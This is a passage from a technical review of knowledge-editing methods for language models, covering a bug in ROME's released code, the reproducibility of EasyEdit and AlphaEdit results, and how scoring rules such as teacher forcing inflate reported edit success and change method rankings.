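| Llama2-7b | 18.65% | 91.27% | 29.37% |

This confirms their explanation, but it isn't much of a solution. Someone who asks the edited model about Minecraft won't know to type a random sentence first, and most paraphrases fail even with that prefix.

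The plain key may not be the better choice for these prompts, even though p-ROME would write the new value at exactly the key used in the test. In GPT-2-XL's edited layer, the keys of first tokens are packed about 24 times more tightly than those of later tokens, so an edit to one first-token key would probably change what the matrix returns for many other words in that position. This is a guess, because neither group reports p-ROME's results for the collapse cases separately.

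Paraphrases are a problem for ordinary edits too. In the published formula, another key receives the new value only to the extent that it resembles the averaged key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the keys of original and reworded prompts for 500 edits on GPT-J. The average cosine similarity between original and reworded keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edits in higher layers also generalized markedly worse. Correcting the code can't remove this limit, which comes from writing each fact under a single key.

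### Does editing still damage models?

The bug does not explain all the damage from sequential editing. *Rebuilding ROME* suggests otherwise when it claims that r-ROME allows large-scale sequential editing "without loss of performance", but it acknowledges in its limitations section that performance on other tasks still declines at scale and that the updates keep growing.

The paper's locality scores also contradict the stronger reading. After 5,000 sequential edits, r-ROME's locality was 59.52, down from 80.62 for separate edits. On related facts that should have stayed the same, the model's average preference for the right answer over the edited one shrank from 26 to 0.16 percentage points. The overall score of 80.20 understates this decline because reliability and generalization stayed high.

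Hu's group also tested this by removing the edits that caused sudden jumps and running the sequence again. The damage was much smaller, but it still built up steadily, and the model's performance declined with it.

Methods that don't use ROME's formula can also badly damage a model. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in sequence to Llama2-7b, which started with a perplexity of 37.25. Fine-tuning raised the perplexity to about 2,170, and MEND raised it to about 44,600. ROME, even with the bug, left it at 37.5 because none of the 107 edits was a collapse case. MEMIT had no disabling edits in Gupta's tests, but it too reached catastrophic forgetting on GPT-J after about 1,400 edits. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) found similar degradation with MEMIT and EMMET, a version of ROME that makes many edits at once.

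The false finding is limited to the claim that ROME, as published, can destroy a model with a single edit. The gradual decline is real, and nobody has shown that the coding error explains the collapse of other methods.

### Which later work uses the corrected version

In a 2024 request, *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked EasyEdit's developers to include r-ROME. They agreed, although a conference deadline delayed the work. EasyEdit now lists ROME and r-ROME as separate methods. This lets researchers reproduce older results, but anyone who selects "ROME" may still get the faulty calculation.

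Later papers vary in which version they use. *O-Edit* (2024), which proposes a sequential editing method, includes the correction as a baseline called R-Edit, alongside ordinary ROME. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) names only ROME and MEMIT as baselines and runs them through EasyEdit. If its ROME is the uncorrected version, an edit could disable the baseline model partway through a sequence and make the new method look better than it is.

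The uncorrected version was still in use in 2026. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, built a graphical interface for EasyEdit and used its ROME method to edit GPT2-XL so that it would place China in Antarctica. "China" was the first token of the prompt, and perplexity rose 50-fold. Two other edits did no harm. One prompt began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token, and the other had "Germany" in the middle. Benz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the denominator of the update formula, but they print the published formula, which uses the same key throughout. The near-zero denominator comes from the formula in the code, which mixes different keys.

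## Do editing libraries reproduce the published results of the methods they contain?

Editing libraries usually reproduce published results if the user keeps to the models, settings and number of edits that the developers prepared for. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran AlphaEdit, a popular editing method, from its official code on three models and two datasets. They came within about two points of the published reliability, generalization and locality scores in all 18 comparisons. But they couldn't match the scores for generated text, and the method failed on some newer models.

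### What the settings control

Like EasyEdit, the AlphaEdit repository has ready-made settings for the three models in the original paper (Llama3-8B, GPT2-XL and GPT-J). A user who picks one of these models doesn't have to choose a layer or a learning rate, and could easily publish scores without knowing either.

ROME and similar methods use gradient descent to find the value for a new answer in small steps. The learning rate controls the size of the steps, and another setting controls their number. If each step closed 10% of the remaining gap, 20 steps would close 88% of the original gap and 25 steps would close 93%. A higher learning rate closes the gap faster but can overshoot, or reach an extreme value that disturbs other facts.

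The layer setting determines which weights change, and edits in higher layers carry over less well to paraphrases, as the GPT-J results in the previous section showed.

Batch size is the number of facts the method writes in one update. AlphaEdit's standard test makes 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so it changes the weights 20 times. With a batch size of one, it would change them 2,000 times. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made up to 4,096 edits to Llama-3 and found that larger batches may degrade the model. Smaller batches require more updates, and long sequences of updates can make the model collapse. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) links this collapse to rapid growth in the size of the edited weights. The paper proves that common update rules can make this growth exponential, and its one-line fix delays collapse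 by more than a factor of four.

Some settings even determine which method a name refers to. "FT-L" and "FT" are both fine-tuning baselines, and the `norm_constraint` setting limits how far the weights can move. A user trying to replicate a paper asked the developers of EasyEdit (2024) whether switching off this constraint was enough to turn FT-L into FT.

Numerical precision matters too. EasyEdit's README tells users to turn off 16-bit arithmetic if they want to reproduce its ROME results on KnowEdit, the developers' own benchmark.

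### Rerunning AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit is designed to write new facts without disturbing old ones. It collects keys for knowledge that the model should keep, and allows only weight changes that leave the outputs for those keys unchanged. Suppose a matrix has two weights, both zero. The preserved key is (1, 0), and the new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8) and a target value of 1. The smallest change that works is (0.6, 0.8), but it also moves the preserved key's output from 0 to 0.6. AlphaEdit would use (0, 1.25), which gives 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for the new key and still gives 0 for the preserved one. It also penalizes changes to the outputs for keys from earlier edits.

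Suresh and Hariharan tested whether this protects existing knowledge, works on other architectures, lasts over long sequences and leaves the model able to write coherent text. They ran the official code, changing it only to fix dependency problems. The table shows the published score followed by the rerun score for 2,000 CounterFact edits. Reliability here uses the same probability comparison as in the r-ROME tests, so chance is about 50.

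| Model | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Consistency | Rerun consistency before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 98.90 → 99.25 | 94.22 → 93.40 | 67.88 → 68.96 | 32.40 → 3.44 | 3.55 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 → 99.50 | 93.95 → 94.60 | 66.39 → 66.05 | 39.38 → 2.57 | 2.89 |
| GPT-J | 99.75 → 99.80 | 96.38 → 96.05 | 75.48 → 75.70 | 42.08 → 15.44 | 14.90 |

The results on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, were almost as close. The largest gap was in generalization on GPT2-XL, where the rerun scored 83.99 and the original paper reported 86.11. This gap is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't just sampling noise, but it wouldn't change any conclusions.

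The reproduced scores only partly support the claim that AlphaEdit preserves existing knowledge. Llama3-8B's locality score on CounterFact fell from 89.48 before editing to 68.96 afterwards. CounterFact tests locality on closely related subjects, whose keys may not be among those AlphaEdit preserves. The drop therefore doesn't contradict the method's mathematical guarantee, but it shows that the guarantee covers less than a user might expect.

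#### The missing text scores

Consistency measures whether the text a model generates about a subject fits the edited fact. Consistency scores in the rerun were 3 to 15 times lower than the published ones. Fluency, which is based on how varied the text is, was 8–15% lower.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect the repository's text-generation function, `generate_fast()`. It processes prompts in batches and starts from the length of the shortest one, which may misalign the stored calculations for longer prompts. When they switched to a standard function and ran prompts one at a time, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values. The edited models' consistency stayed low, and their text was still incoherent. The researchers couldn't determine whether another coding problem or damage from the edits caused this.

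The consistency scores in the table don't show whether the published results were reproduced, because the unedited models scored about as badly as the edited ones. The original team got much higher scores, presumably with the same function, so a newer version of a dependency may have broken that function. This is a guess, but anyone with the older versions could test it.

#### Newer models

The repository has no settings for the five newer models that Suresh and Hariharan tried, so they wrote their own. They chose layers roughly 15–30% of the way through each network and adjusted the names the code uses to find those layers. They also wrote a script to score the models before editing, which the main code didn't do.

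| Model | CounterFact reliability, before → after | ZsRE reliability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 15.25 → 91.70 | 29.85 → 88.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.20 → 97.45 | 32.66 → 92.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.65 → 99.80 | 40.93 → 96.81 |
| Gemma2-2B | 12.80 → 45.25 | 10.85 → 0.43 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 46.35 → 48.85 | 2.15 → 0.00 |

Gemma-2's scores were initially near zero on both datasets, partly because of a scoring error. Its tokenizer puts a start marker before every piece of text, including the target answer, so the code checked the marker's probability instead of the answer's. The table shows the corrected scores, which are still poor.

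Suresh and Hariharan blame a normalization step that Gemma-2 applies to the edited layer's output. AlphaEdit chooses its target value on the assumption that the output passes through unchanged, but normalization rescales it. This could explain why the model doesn't learn new facts. But it can't explain damage to preserved keys, because if the edit doesn't change the layer's output for a key, it doesn't change the normalized output either. The settings could also be at fault, since the researchers describe no search for better layers or learning rates.

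Phi-3's result may not be evidence about AlphaEdit. Before any editing, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 as the capital of France and "Berlin" 0.00017, yet it wrote fluent and factually coherent text. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's unusual architecture interferes with the editing method, or that the model needs a conversational prompt. Their diagnostics point to the simpler possibility of a scoring error. Phi-3's tokenizer split "Paris" into two tokens, and the first is a bare space in the Llama vocabulary that Phi-3 borrows. If the scoring code expects this extra space, it will give a tiny probability to every answer, right or wrong.

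The prompt format lowered some consistency scores, however well the edit had worked. The test gives the model only the name of a subject, but instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. Without it, they often gave truncated or empty answers.

#### Longer sequences

The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 and report these reliability scores on CounterFact:

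| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.45 | 48.24 | 47.51 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.25 | 49.02 | 69.35 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.50 | 49.22 | 48.48 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 | 48.28 | 97.83 |

They conclude that AlphaEdit's protection breaks down at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery at 10,000 is real, which it almost certainly isn't. To average 97.83% over 10,000 edits, the model must have retained at least 95.7% of the first 5,000. Yet only 48.28% of those worked when tested after 5,000 edits, and later edits about other facts couldn't have repaired the rest. Unless the 5,000 and 10,000 columns cover different edits, something probably went wrong in the 5,000-edit test.

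General ability tests give better evidence of a limit. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama3-8B scored 0.61 before editing, 0.60 after 3,000 edits, 0.52 after 5,000 and 0.11 after 10,000. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, it scored 0.84 after 5,000 edits and 0.33 after 6,000.

The smaller Llama3.2-3B deteriorated much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits and to 0.09 after 2,000. Its CounterFact reliability after 2,000 edits was still 97.45. This weakens the researchers' conclusion that AlphaEdit avoids abrupt collapse. A library can therefore reproduce excellent editing scores on a model that has lost most of its general ability.

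### A setting that undoes the edit

EasyEdit users set `sequential_edit=False` for single editing, which restores the model's original weights after each edit, according to the README. But the README's sample code uses the same setting and labels the returned model "post-edit model".

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) reports that EasyEdit restores the weights before it returns the model, so any text the user then generates comes from the unedited model. In the Watts Humphrey example, EasyEdit could correctly report that the edit to "University of Michigan" succeeded, but the returned model would still answer "Illinois Institute of Technology". A researcher who scored that text would conclude that the method had perfect locality but almost never worked.

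The naming is also confusing. In the ROME documentation by zjunlp, the group that develops EasyEdit, the corresponding argument is `keep_original_weight`. Its default value, `False`, means that edits accumulate.

Singh solved the problem by setting `sequential_edit=True`, saving the weights before each edit, and restoring them only after generating the text. The paper says a later section will discuss the problem further, but none does, so it's unclear which of Singh's earlier results were affected.

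That later section instead describes a bug in Singh's own editor, INLAY, which stores edits in a separate table rather than changing the model's weights. When a question matches an entry, INLAY makes the stored answer more probable. Several checks are supposed to stop it from responding to unrelated questions. The code that generated text skipped two of these checks, although the code that calculated scores could apply them. Singh had therefore measured the benefit of a safeguard that was inactive in the published runs.

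Fixing the bug made little difference to INLAY's scores on RippleEdits, which tests whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other related facts intact. The score rose from 0.2253 to 0.2283 on GPT-J and from 0.2871 to 0.2891 on Qwen2.5-7B. Singh calls these changes noise. But the paper also says that a second bug "invalidated" an earlier round of RippleEdits results, which is hard to reconcile with such small changes unless that bug is different from the one fixed here.

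#### One scoring rule for every method

Singh also compared methods that normally report different metrics, counting an edit as successful if the generated text contained the new answer or an accepted alias, ignoring capital letters and accents. On 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 89.12%, ROME and MEMIT 83.67%, and WISE 66.67%. By EasyEdit's own metric, WISE succeeded on 141 of the 147 edits, or 96%. WISE keeps edits in a side memory and checks for each question whether to use it, and Singh thinks this check sometimes fails during generation.

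Scoring all the methods by one rule makes them easier to compare with one another but harder to compare with their published results. This rule is also crude, because a model that wrote "not English" would get credit for "English".

Singh's appendix doesn't follow the rule. It uses EasyEdit's metric for most results. On 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, it gives ROME a reliability of 98.8% and AlphaEdit only 46.8%, which reverses their order. Suresh and Hariharan got 99.8% for AlphaEdit on the same model and dataset, using the official code and the probability comparison. The change of metric may not fully explain the difference, because EasyEdit's standard metric uses teacher forcing, which should be easier than free generation, yet AlphaEdit did much worse on it. The two sets of runs may have used different settings as well as different samples.

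### A rerun that nearly agreed

In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) studied whether editing methods could make a model forget information. They first ran three of EasyEdit's methods on Llama-2-7B with the ZsRE dataset and compared the results with the library's reported scores. One of the three, IKE, doesn't change the model's weights but puts examples of the new fact in the prompt.

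| Method | Source | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | EasyEdit | 0.925 | 0.870 | 0.996 |
| ROME | Rerun | 0.962 | 0.910 | 0.984 |
| IKE | EasyEdit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| IKE | Rerun | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.641 |
| WISE | EasyEdit | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| WISE | Rerun | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

One replication used EasyEdit's settings except for ROME's learning rate, which was changed to 0.1. ROME's reliability and generalization rose while its locality fell slightly, as we'd expect from a stronger edit. But WISE's reliability also rose, by four points, with no change in its settings, so the learning rate may not explain ROME's changes. When another user asked about replication, EasyEdit's developers said that newer Python libraries or improvements to EasyEdit could produce better scores than those reported.

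It therefore seems normal for two runs of the same library to differ by four or five points. That difference is too large for anyone to rank methods whose published scores are two points apart.

The comparison shows that EasyEdit gets roughly the same score when rerun, not that it reproduces ROME's original results. ROME was published in 2022, before Llama-2 existed, so the 0.925 is EasyEdit's own score.

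Settings that gave good agreement on ZsRE did not necessarily suit another task. When Hossain and Kagal used ROME to replace facts about fictional authors with incorrect ones, its reliability was 0.046 and the model produced gibberish. They tried other learning rates and limits on the size of the edit, but couldn't restore reasonable performance. They think the accumulated edits probably caused this.

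Singh's results for ROME in EasyEdit differ more from earlier work. In sequential editing, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J models edited with ROME both lost all their edits and all locality within 25 edits, whereas Gupta's group had seen collapse only after 100 to 1,000. The mismatched keys in ROME's released code could cause this, but at a rate of one disabling edit in 258 on GPT-J, the chance of one occurring in the first 25 is less than 10%.

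### When researchers improve the baselines

Some researchers deliberately change the methods they compare against. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with AlphaEdit's setup of 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They took the layers from EasyEdit and gave every baseline AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits. MEMIT, which AlphaEdit had beaten in its original paper, now came out ahead. The scores are reliability, measured by exact match:

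| Dataset | AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | Improved MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | Improved MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 98.2 | 86.0 | 93.4 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 95.5 | 82.4 | 96.5 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4 | 77.5 | 42.0 | 58.0 |

Comparing AlphaEdit with a version of MEMIT that also penalizes disturbing earlier edits is a fairer test of AlphaEdit's main idea, which is to restrict edits to harmless directions. AlphaEdit adds both the restriction and the penalty, so beating a version of MEMIT with neither doesn't show which one helped. When both methods have the penalty, the restriction no longer gives AlphaEdit an advantage in reliability. The restriction could still protect unrelated knowledge better, but these scores don't measure that.

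*The Labyrinth and the Thread* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis and experiments. It argues that stability in sequential editing comes mainly from making each edit behave as if the method had applied all the edits together, rather than from special constraints. The penalty for disturbing earlier edits brings a method closer to this behavior.

Improving the baselines also helped Liu and colleagues show that edited models ignore the meaning of a prompt. They found that models edited with MEMIT still gave the new answer 69.4% of the time on Multi-CounterFact after they added "not" to the question. If the baselines had been weak, readers might have objected that the researchers had run the methods badly.

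Liu and colleagues state clearly that they changed the baselines, but their main tables don't include the original versions. The "MEMIT" in those tables has an added penalty, so it isn't the MEMIT of earlier papers. A reader who compared its score of 98.2 with an older one might attribute the difference to the model or the dataset, when it could come from the penalty. A row for unmodified MEMIT would have shown how much the penalty changed the score and linked the results to earlier work.

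## Why can the same edits score 96% under one evaluation and 39% under another?

The higher score comes from an evaluation that feeds the model most of the right answer and cuts off its output at the right length, while the lower score comes from letting the model answer by itself. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, scored the same edited models both ways, and average reliability on their own question-answering dataset fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. For most methods, the largest cause of the drop was the text the model wrote past the first evaluation's cutoff.

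### Five scoring rules and one answer

In the Watts Humphrey example, the edit replaces "Illinois Institute of Technology" with "University of Michigan", which is three tokens if each word is one token. Researchers have at least five ways to check whether the edit worked, and each still appears in papers from 2026.

The most lenient rule counts an edit as successful if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is the standard rule for CounterFact, and *HiEdit* (2026) uses it.

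Token match under teacher forcing is the traditional rule in EasyEdit, and *KLOD* (2026) uses it. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v}\,p(v\mid x,y_{<t})=y_t\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the correct tokens before position $t$. The score is the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the right one.

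In free generation, the model conditions on its own earlier tokens instead of $y_{<t}$. *HoReN* (2026) uses free generation but still stops the model after $m$ tokens and reports the share that match. Exact match is stricter because it requires every token to be right.

Substring match looks for the answer anywhere in the generated text. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to outputs no longer than the old or new answer, whichever has more tokens. Finally, a second language model can act as judge, using the question and the target to label the generated text correct or incorrect.

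The table applies these rules to five imaginary edited models. In each, the new answer is more probable than the old one. If the evaluator supplied "University", each model would continue with "of Michigan", except where "Chicago" is more probable.

| What the model writes by itself | New answer more probable than old | Token match, teacher forcing | Token match, free generation | Exact match, first three tokens | Substring match | Judge, full text |
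|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University of Michigan University of Michigan University of… | Yes | 3/3 | 3/3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| University of Chicago | Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | No | No | No |
| Stanford University in California | Yes | 2/3 | 0/3 | No | No | No |
| He studied at the University of Michigan | Yes | 2/3 | 0/3 | No | Yes | Yes |

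The model that answers "Stanford" passes the probability test because the test compares only the new answer, Michigan, with the original one, Illinois. If Stanford has a probability of 50%, Michigan 6% and Illinois 2%, the edit counts as a success. Teacher forcing also gives this model two thirds of the marks, because it supplies the start of the correct phrase, which the model would not have produced itself, and the model then predicts the rest correctly.

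The model that gives the right answer and then keeps generating text passes every check except the judge, because the judge's instructions from Yang and colleagues list a repeated right answer as an example of an incorrect one. Token match and exact match penalize the model that answers correctly in a full sentence, because its answer starts with "He".

### Taking the evaluation apart

Yang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, MEND, WISE, GRACE (which stores edits in a lookup table outside the model's weights) and FT-M (fine-tuning on the new answer). They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, using a fresh copy of the model for each edit. They used the corrected version of ROME, so the mismatched keys in the original code can't explain their results.

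The study used three datasets. ZsRE and CounterFact had 10,000 edits each. The third, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering collections, and the study tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing.

The usual evaluation gives the model a bare question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the target's length and counts matching tokens. Their stricter one puts a short instruction before the question and lets the model generate freely until it produces a stop signal, such as a period or a line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer. These are the averages over all methods and models:

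| Dataset | Reliability, usual → stricter | Generalization, usual → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% → 43.8% | 79.2% → 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% → 55.7% | 40.5% → 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% → 38.9% | 77.9% → 35.1% |

(Yang and colleagues lead the published version with a drop from 96.8% to 38.5%. Those are the averages for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit.)

QAEdit can't be the main cause, because scores also fall by 40 to 50 points on the two established datasets. The stricter evaluation can also raise scores. On CounterFact paraphrases, ROME's score on Llama-3-8b rose from 42.2% to 49.1%, perhaps because a judge can accept a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

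To find the cause, Yang and colleagues varied the four parts of the evaluation one at a time on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. They left out MEND, which doesn't work with this model.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare question** | | | | | |
| Teacher forcing, token match | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Free generation to target length, token match | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.765 |
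| Free generation to target length, judge | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.700 |
| Model decides where to stop, judge | 0.202 | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| **Instruction added** | | | | | |
| Teacher forcing, token match | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Free generation to target length, token match | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Model decides where to stop, judge | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

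With a bare question, ROME scores 0.985 under teacher forcing and 0.967 when the model builds on its own tokens. Replacing token match with a judge lowers the score to 0.954. When the model also decides where to stop, the score falls to 0.478, which accounts for about 94% of the total drop.

The published abstract calls teacher forcing the most severe problem because it leaks the content and length of the right answer. For ROME on bare questions, nearly all the score inflation comes from leaking the length. Papers that switch to free generation but still cut the output at the target's length, as *HoReN* does, therefore fix only the smaller leak.

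The content leak matters more when the prompt contains an instruction. Switching to free generation then lowers ROME's score by 8 points and WISE's by 25. But the instruction also helps the models stop generating. With it, FT-M's score under the judge rises from 0.202 to 0.528, even though its fixed-length score falls.

After giving the right answer, some models repeated it and others added false information. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Under the judge's instructions, both count as failures, although a user would learn the right fact from the first and be misled by the second. Part of ROME's 48-point drop may therefore reflect clumsy output more than wrong information. Unedited models can also ramble, so editing may not have caused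 all of the drop.

The added instruction was mild and generic, whereas *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tests sentences designed to distract the model. If an edit moves Tim Cook from Apple to Amazon, for instance, the preceding sentence might mention the iPhone. With MEMIT, edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with no preceding text and 69.1% of the time after a sentence containing a word closely tied to the old answer. Words tied to the new answer also lowered success, to 78.1%, so part of the drop comes from having any unfamiliar text in front.

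Yang and colleagues traced teacher forcing to the evaluation code released with ROME and IKE, which later researchers reused. By their account, even *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) inherited it, although that paper had collected more than 6,000 real model errors because earlier benchmarks didn't show how well editing corrects such errors. Practice has since begun to change. EasyEdit now offers both evaluations, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core metric.

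### When the best method changes

The methods rank differently under the two evaluations. GRACE ranks second of five on a bare question with teacher forcing, but last under the full stricter evaluation, where it gets nothing right. ROME moves from third to first. Uniform inflation of the scores would be fairly harmless, because researchers could still tell which method was best.

Yang and colleagues say the declines of GRACE and WISE come mainly from wrong information after a right answer. Their breakdown supports this for WISE but not for GRACE. With the instruction in the prompt, the judge gave GRACE 0.003 even when the evaluator cut the output at the target's length, so GRACE was producing almost no right answers. The instruction itself caused GRACE's decline. GRACE applies an edit only when the model's internal state is close to a stored entry, and a few extra words in the prompt probably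 move the state too far from that entry.

GRACE's score of 0.412 under teacher forcing with an instruction may not indicate even partial success. Other researchers have found that unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 38% to 46% on ZsRE under teacher forcing, because the model can often predict the rest of an answer from its beginning.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, also found that editor rankings depend on the rule. They compared MEMIT with three other editors: LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights; an in-context editor, which puts all the new facts in the prompt; and a retriever, which puts in only the four most relevant ones. These results are for GPT-J on 2,048 CounterFact examples, with 16 edits at a time. The scores combine questions about edited facts with questions whose answers should stay the same.

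| Scoring rule | Retriever | In-context | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old answer more probable, as appropriate | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.614 |
| Token match, teacher forcing | 0.365 | 0.391 | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.095 |
| Substring match, 20 generated tokens | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first under the probability rule, which its developers chose for this dataset, and last under token match. Pohl and colleagues write that it also ranks last under substring match, but LoRA's score there is lower. Someone who read only the usual CounterFact results would pick MEMIT, even though either of the prompt-based editors would do better if they needed the model to write the new facts.

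On RippleEdits, the unedited GPT-J scored lowest under token match (0.353) but above every editor under substring match (0.543). Some of the questions test whether the model still gives correct answers that it gave before editing, and an unedited model gets all of those right. A benchmark that combines these questions with ones that test the edit itself can therefore give a high score to a model that hasn't been edited.

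#### The number of edits

Rankings also depend on how many facts are edited at once. Pohl and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 2,048 edits. The in-context editor did well with small batches, but on ZsRE and CounterFact its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 edits because the new facts no longer fit in the prompt. MEMIT's accuracy fell much less. They had tuned LoRA for batches of 16, and it mostly did worse with larger ones, so a benchmark with a fixed batch size can favor a method tuned for that size.

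Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. Neither reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 QAEdit edits.

They also applied 1,000 edits one by one to all three models. Under the stricter evaluation, FT-M averaged 40.5% reliability and the other methods 2.8%. (The paper gives 9.3% for the others, but that average includes FT-M.) FT-M's locality was at most 20% on any of the models, so many of its edits held, but most of the models' answers to unrelated questions changed. GRACE had perfect locality and about 2% reliability, which is roughly what a method that changed nothing would get.

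### Measuring what should stay the same

Most locality tests compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's rather than with the model's answers before editing, which may already have differed from the dataset's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this with 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Llama-3-8B-Instruct's response was consistent with the dataset's answer only 33% of the time before any editing.

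They then scored the unedited model with the usual locality metrics. Under token match with teacher forcing, it got 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it couldn't. With so small a gap, the metric is unlikely to show when an edit destroys a fact the model knew. Requiring the whole answer to match was no better, because the model scored 0.5% even on questions it could answer, probably because it phrased most of its answers differently.

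For CounterFact, researchers usually check whether the old answer is still more probable than the newly edited one on a related question. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology, where Mike also works. When asked about Mike's employer, the edited model should still assign the institute a higher probability than Humphrey's new employer. This test detects a new fact spreading to the wrong person, but it misses any other kind of damage.

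Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the original. One of their metrics takes each model's $k$ most probable next tokens after a question and reports the share that appear on both lists. If four of the top five tokens appear on both, the score is 80%. With $k=1$, the metric shows only whether the most probable token is still the same.

One study tested ten editing methods on CounterFact and ZsRE, making 2,000 edits in a single batch, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

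| Metric | Kendall's τ between the two datasets |
|---|---|
| Success on edited prompts | 0.98 |
| Locality, whole answer must match | 0.28 |
| Locality, probability comparison on CounterFact and token match on ZsRE | −0.09 |
| Locality, same most probable next token | 0.97 |
| Locality, overlap of top five tokens | 0.79 |

The −0.09 is less serious than it looks because it comes from comparing two different metrics. ZsRE has no old answer for the probability comparison, so Liu and colleagues used token match instead, as is common practice. The 0.28 is fairer but still low. Several of the ten methods also had almost identical scores, so their order is partly due to chance.

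The metrics can give very different results for the same editor. On ZsRE, Adaedit had the best locality of all ten methods under both usual metrics, and even scored higher than the unedited model. But after editing, the model's most probable next token was unchanged on only 13.8% of questions.

The model may not have forgotten the other 86%. Its rate of whole-answer matches rose from 0.2% to 10.0%, which suggests that editing taught it to answer in a few words, as the dataset does. If a model starts with the answer instead of "The", its first token changes even though it knows the same facts. The new metrics use only that first token, so they can't distinguish a change of style from a loss of knowledge.

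The new metrics also bear on the claim that AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT score almost the same under the usual comparison, at 87.2% and 87.7%. But the most probable next token stayed the same 71.2% of the time with AlphaEdit and 76.8% with MEMIT. On ZsRE the gap was wider, at 32.6% against 46.0%. In this test, at least, AlphaEdit changed the model's behavior on unrelated questions more than MEMIT did.

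Neither kind of locality metric can replace testing general ability. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested five combinations of model and method with their published settings. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of them had fallen to chance on MMLU, while edit success stayed at 100% and the usual locality scores looked fine.

Anand also found subtler damage in a MEMIT-edited model whose MMLU score had fallen only from 62.8% to 60.5%. When a retrieved document contradicted what the model had learned about an unedited fact, the model became worse at choosing between the two. The error rate in the most confident quarter of its decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

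### Does the model use the new fact?

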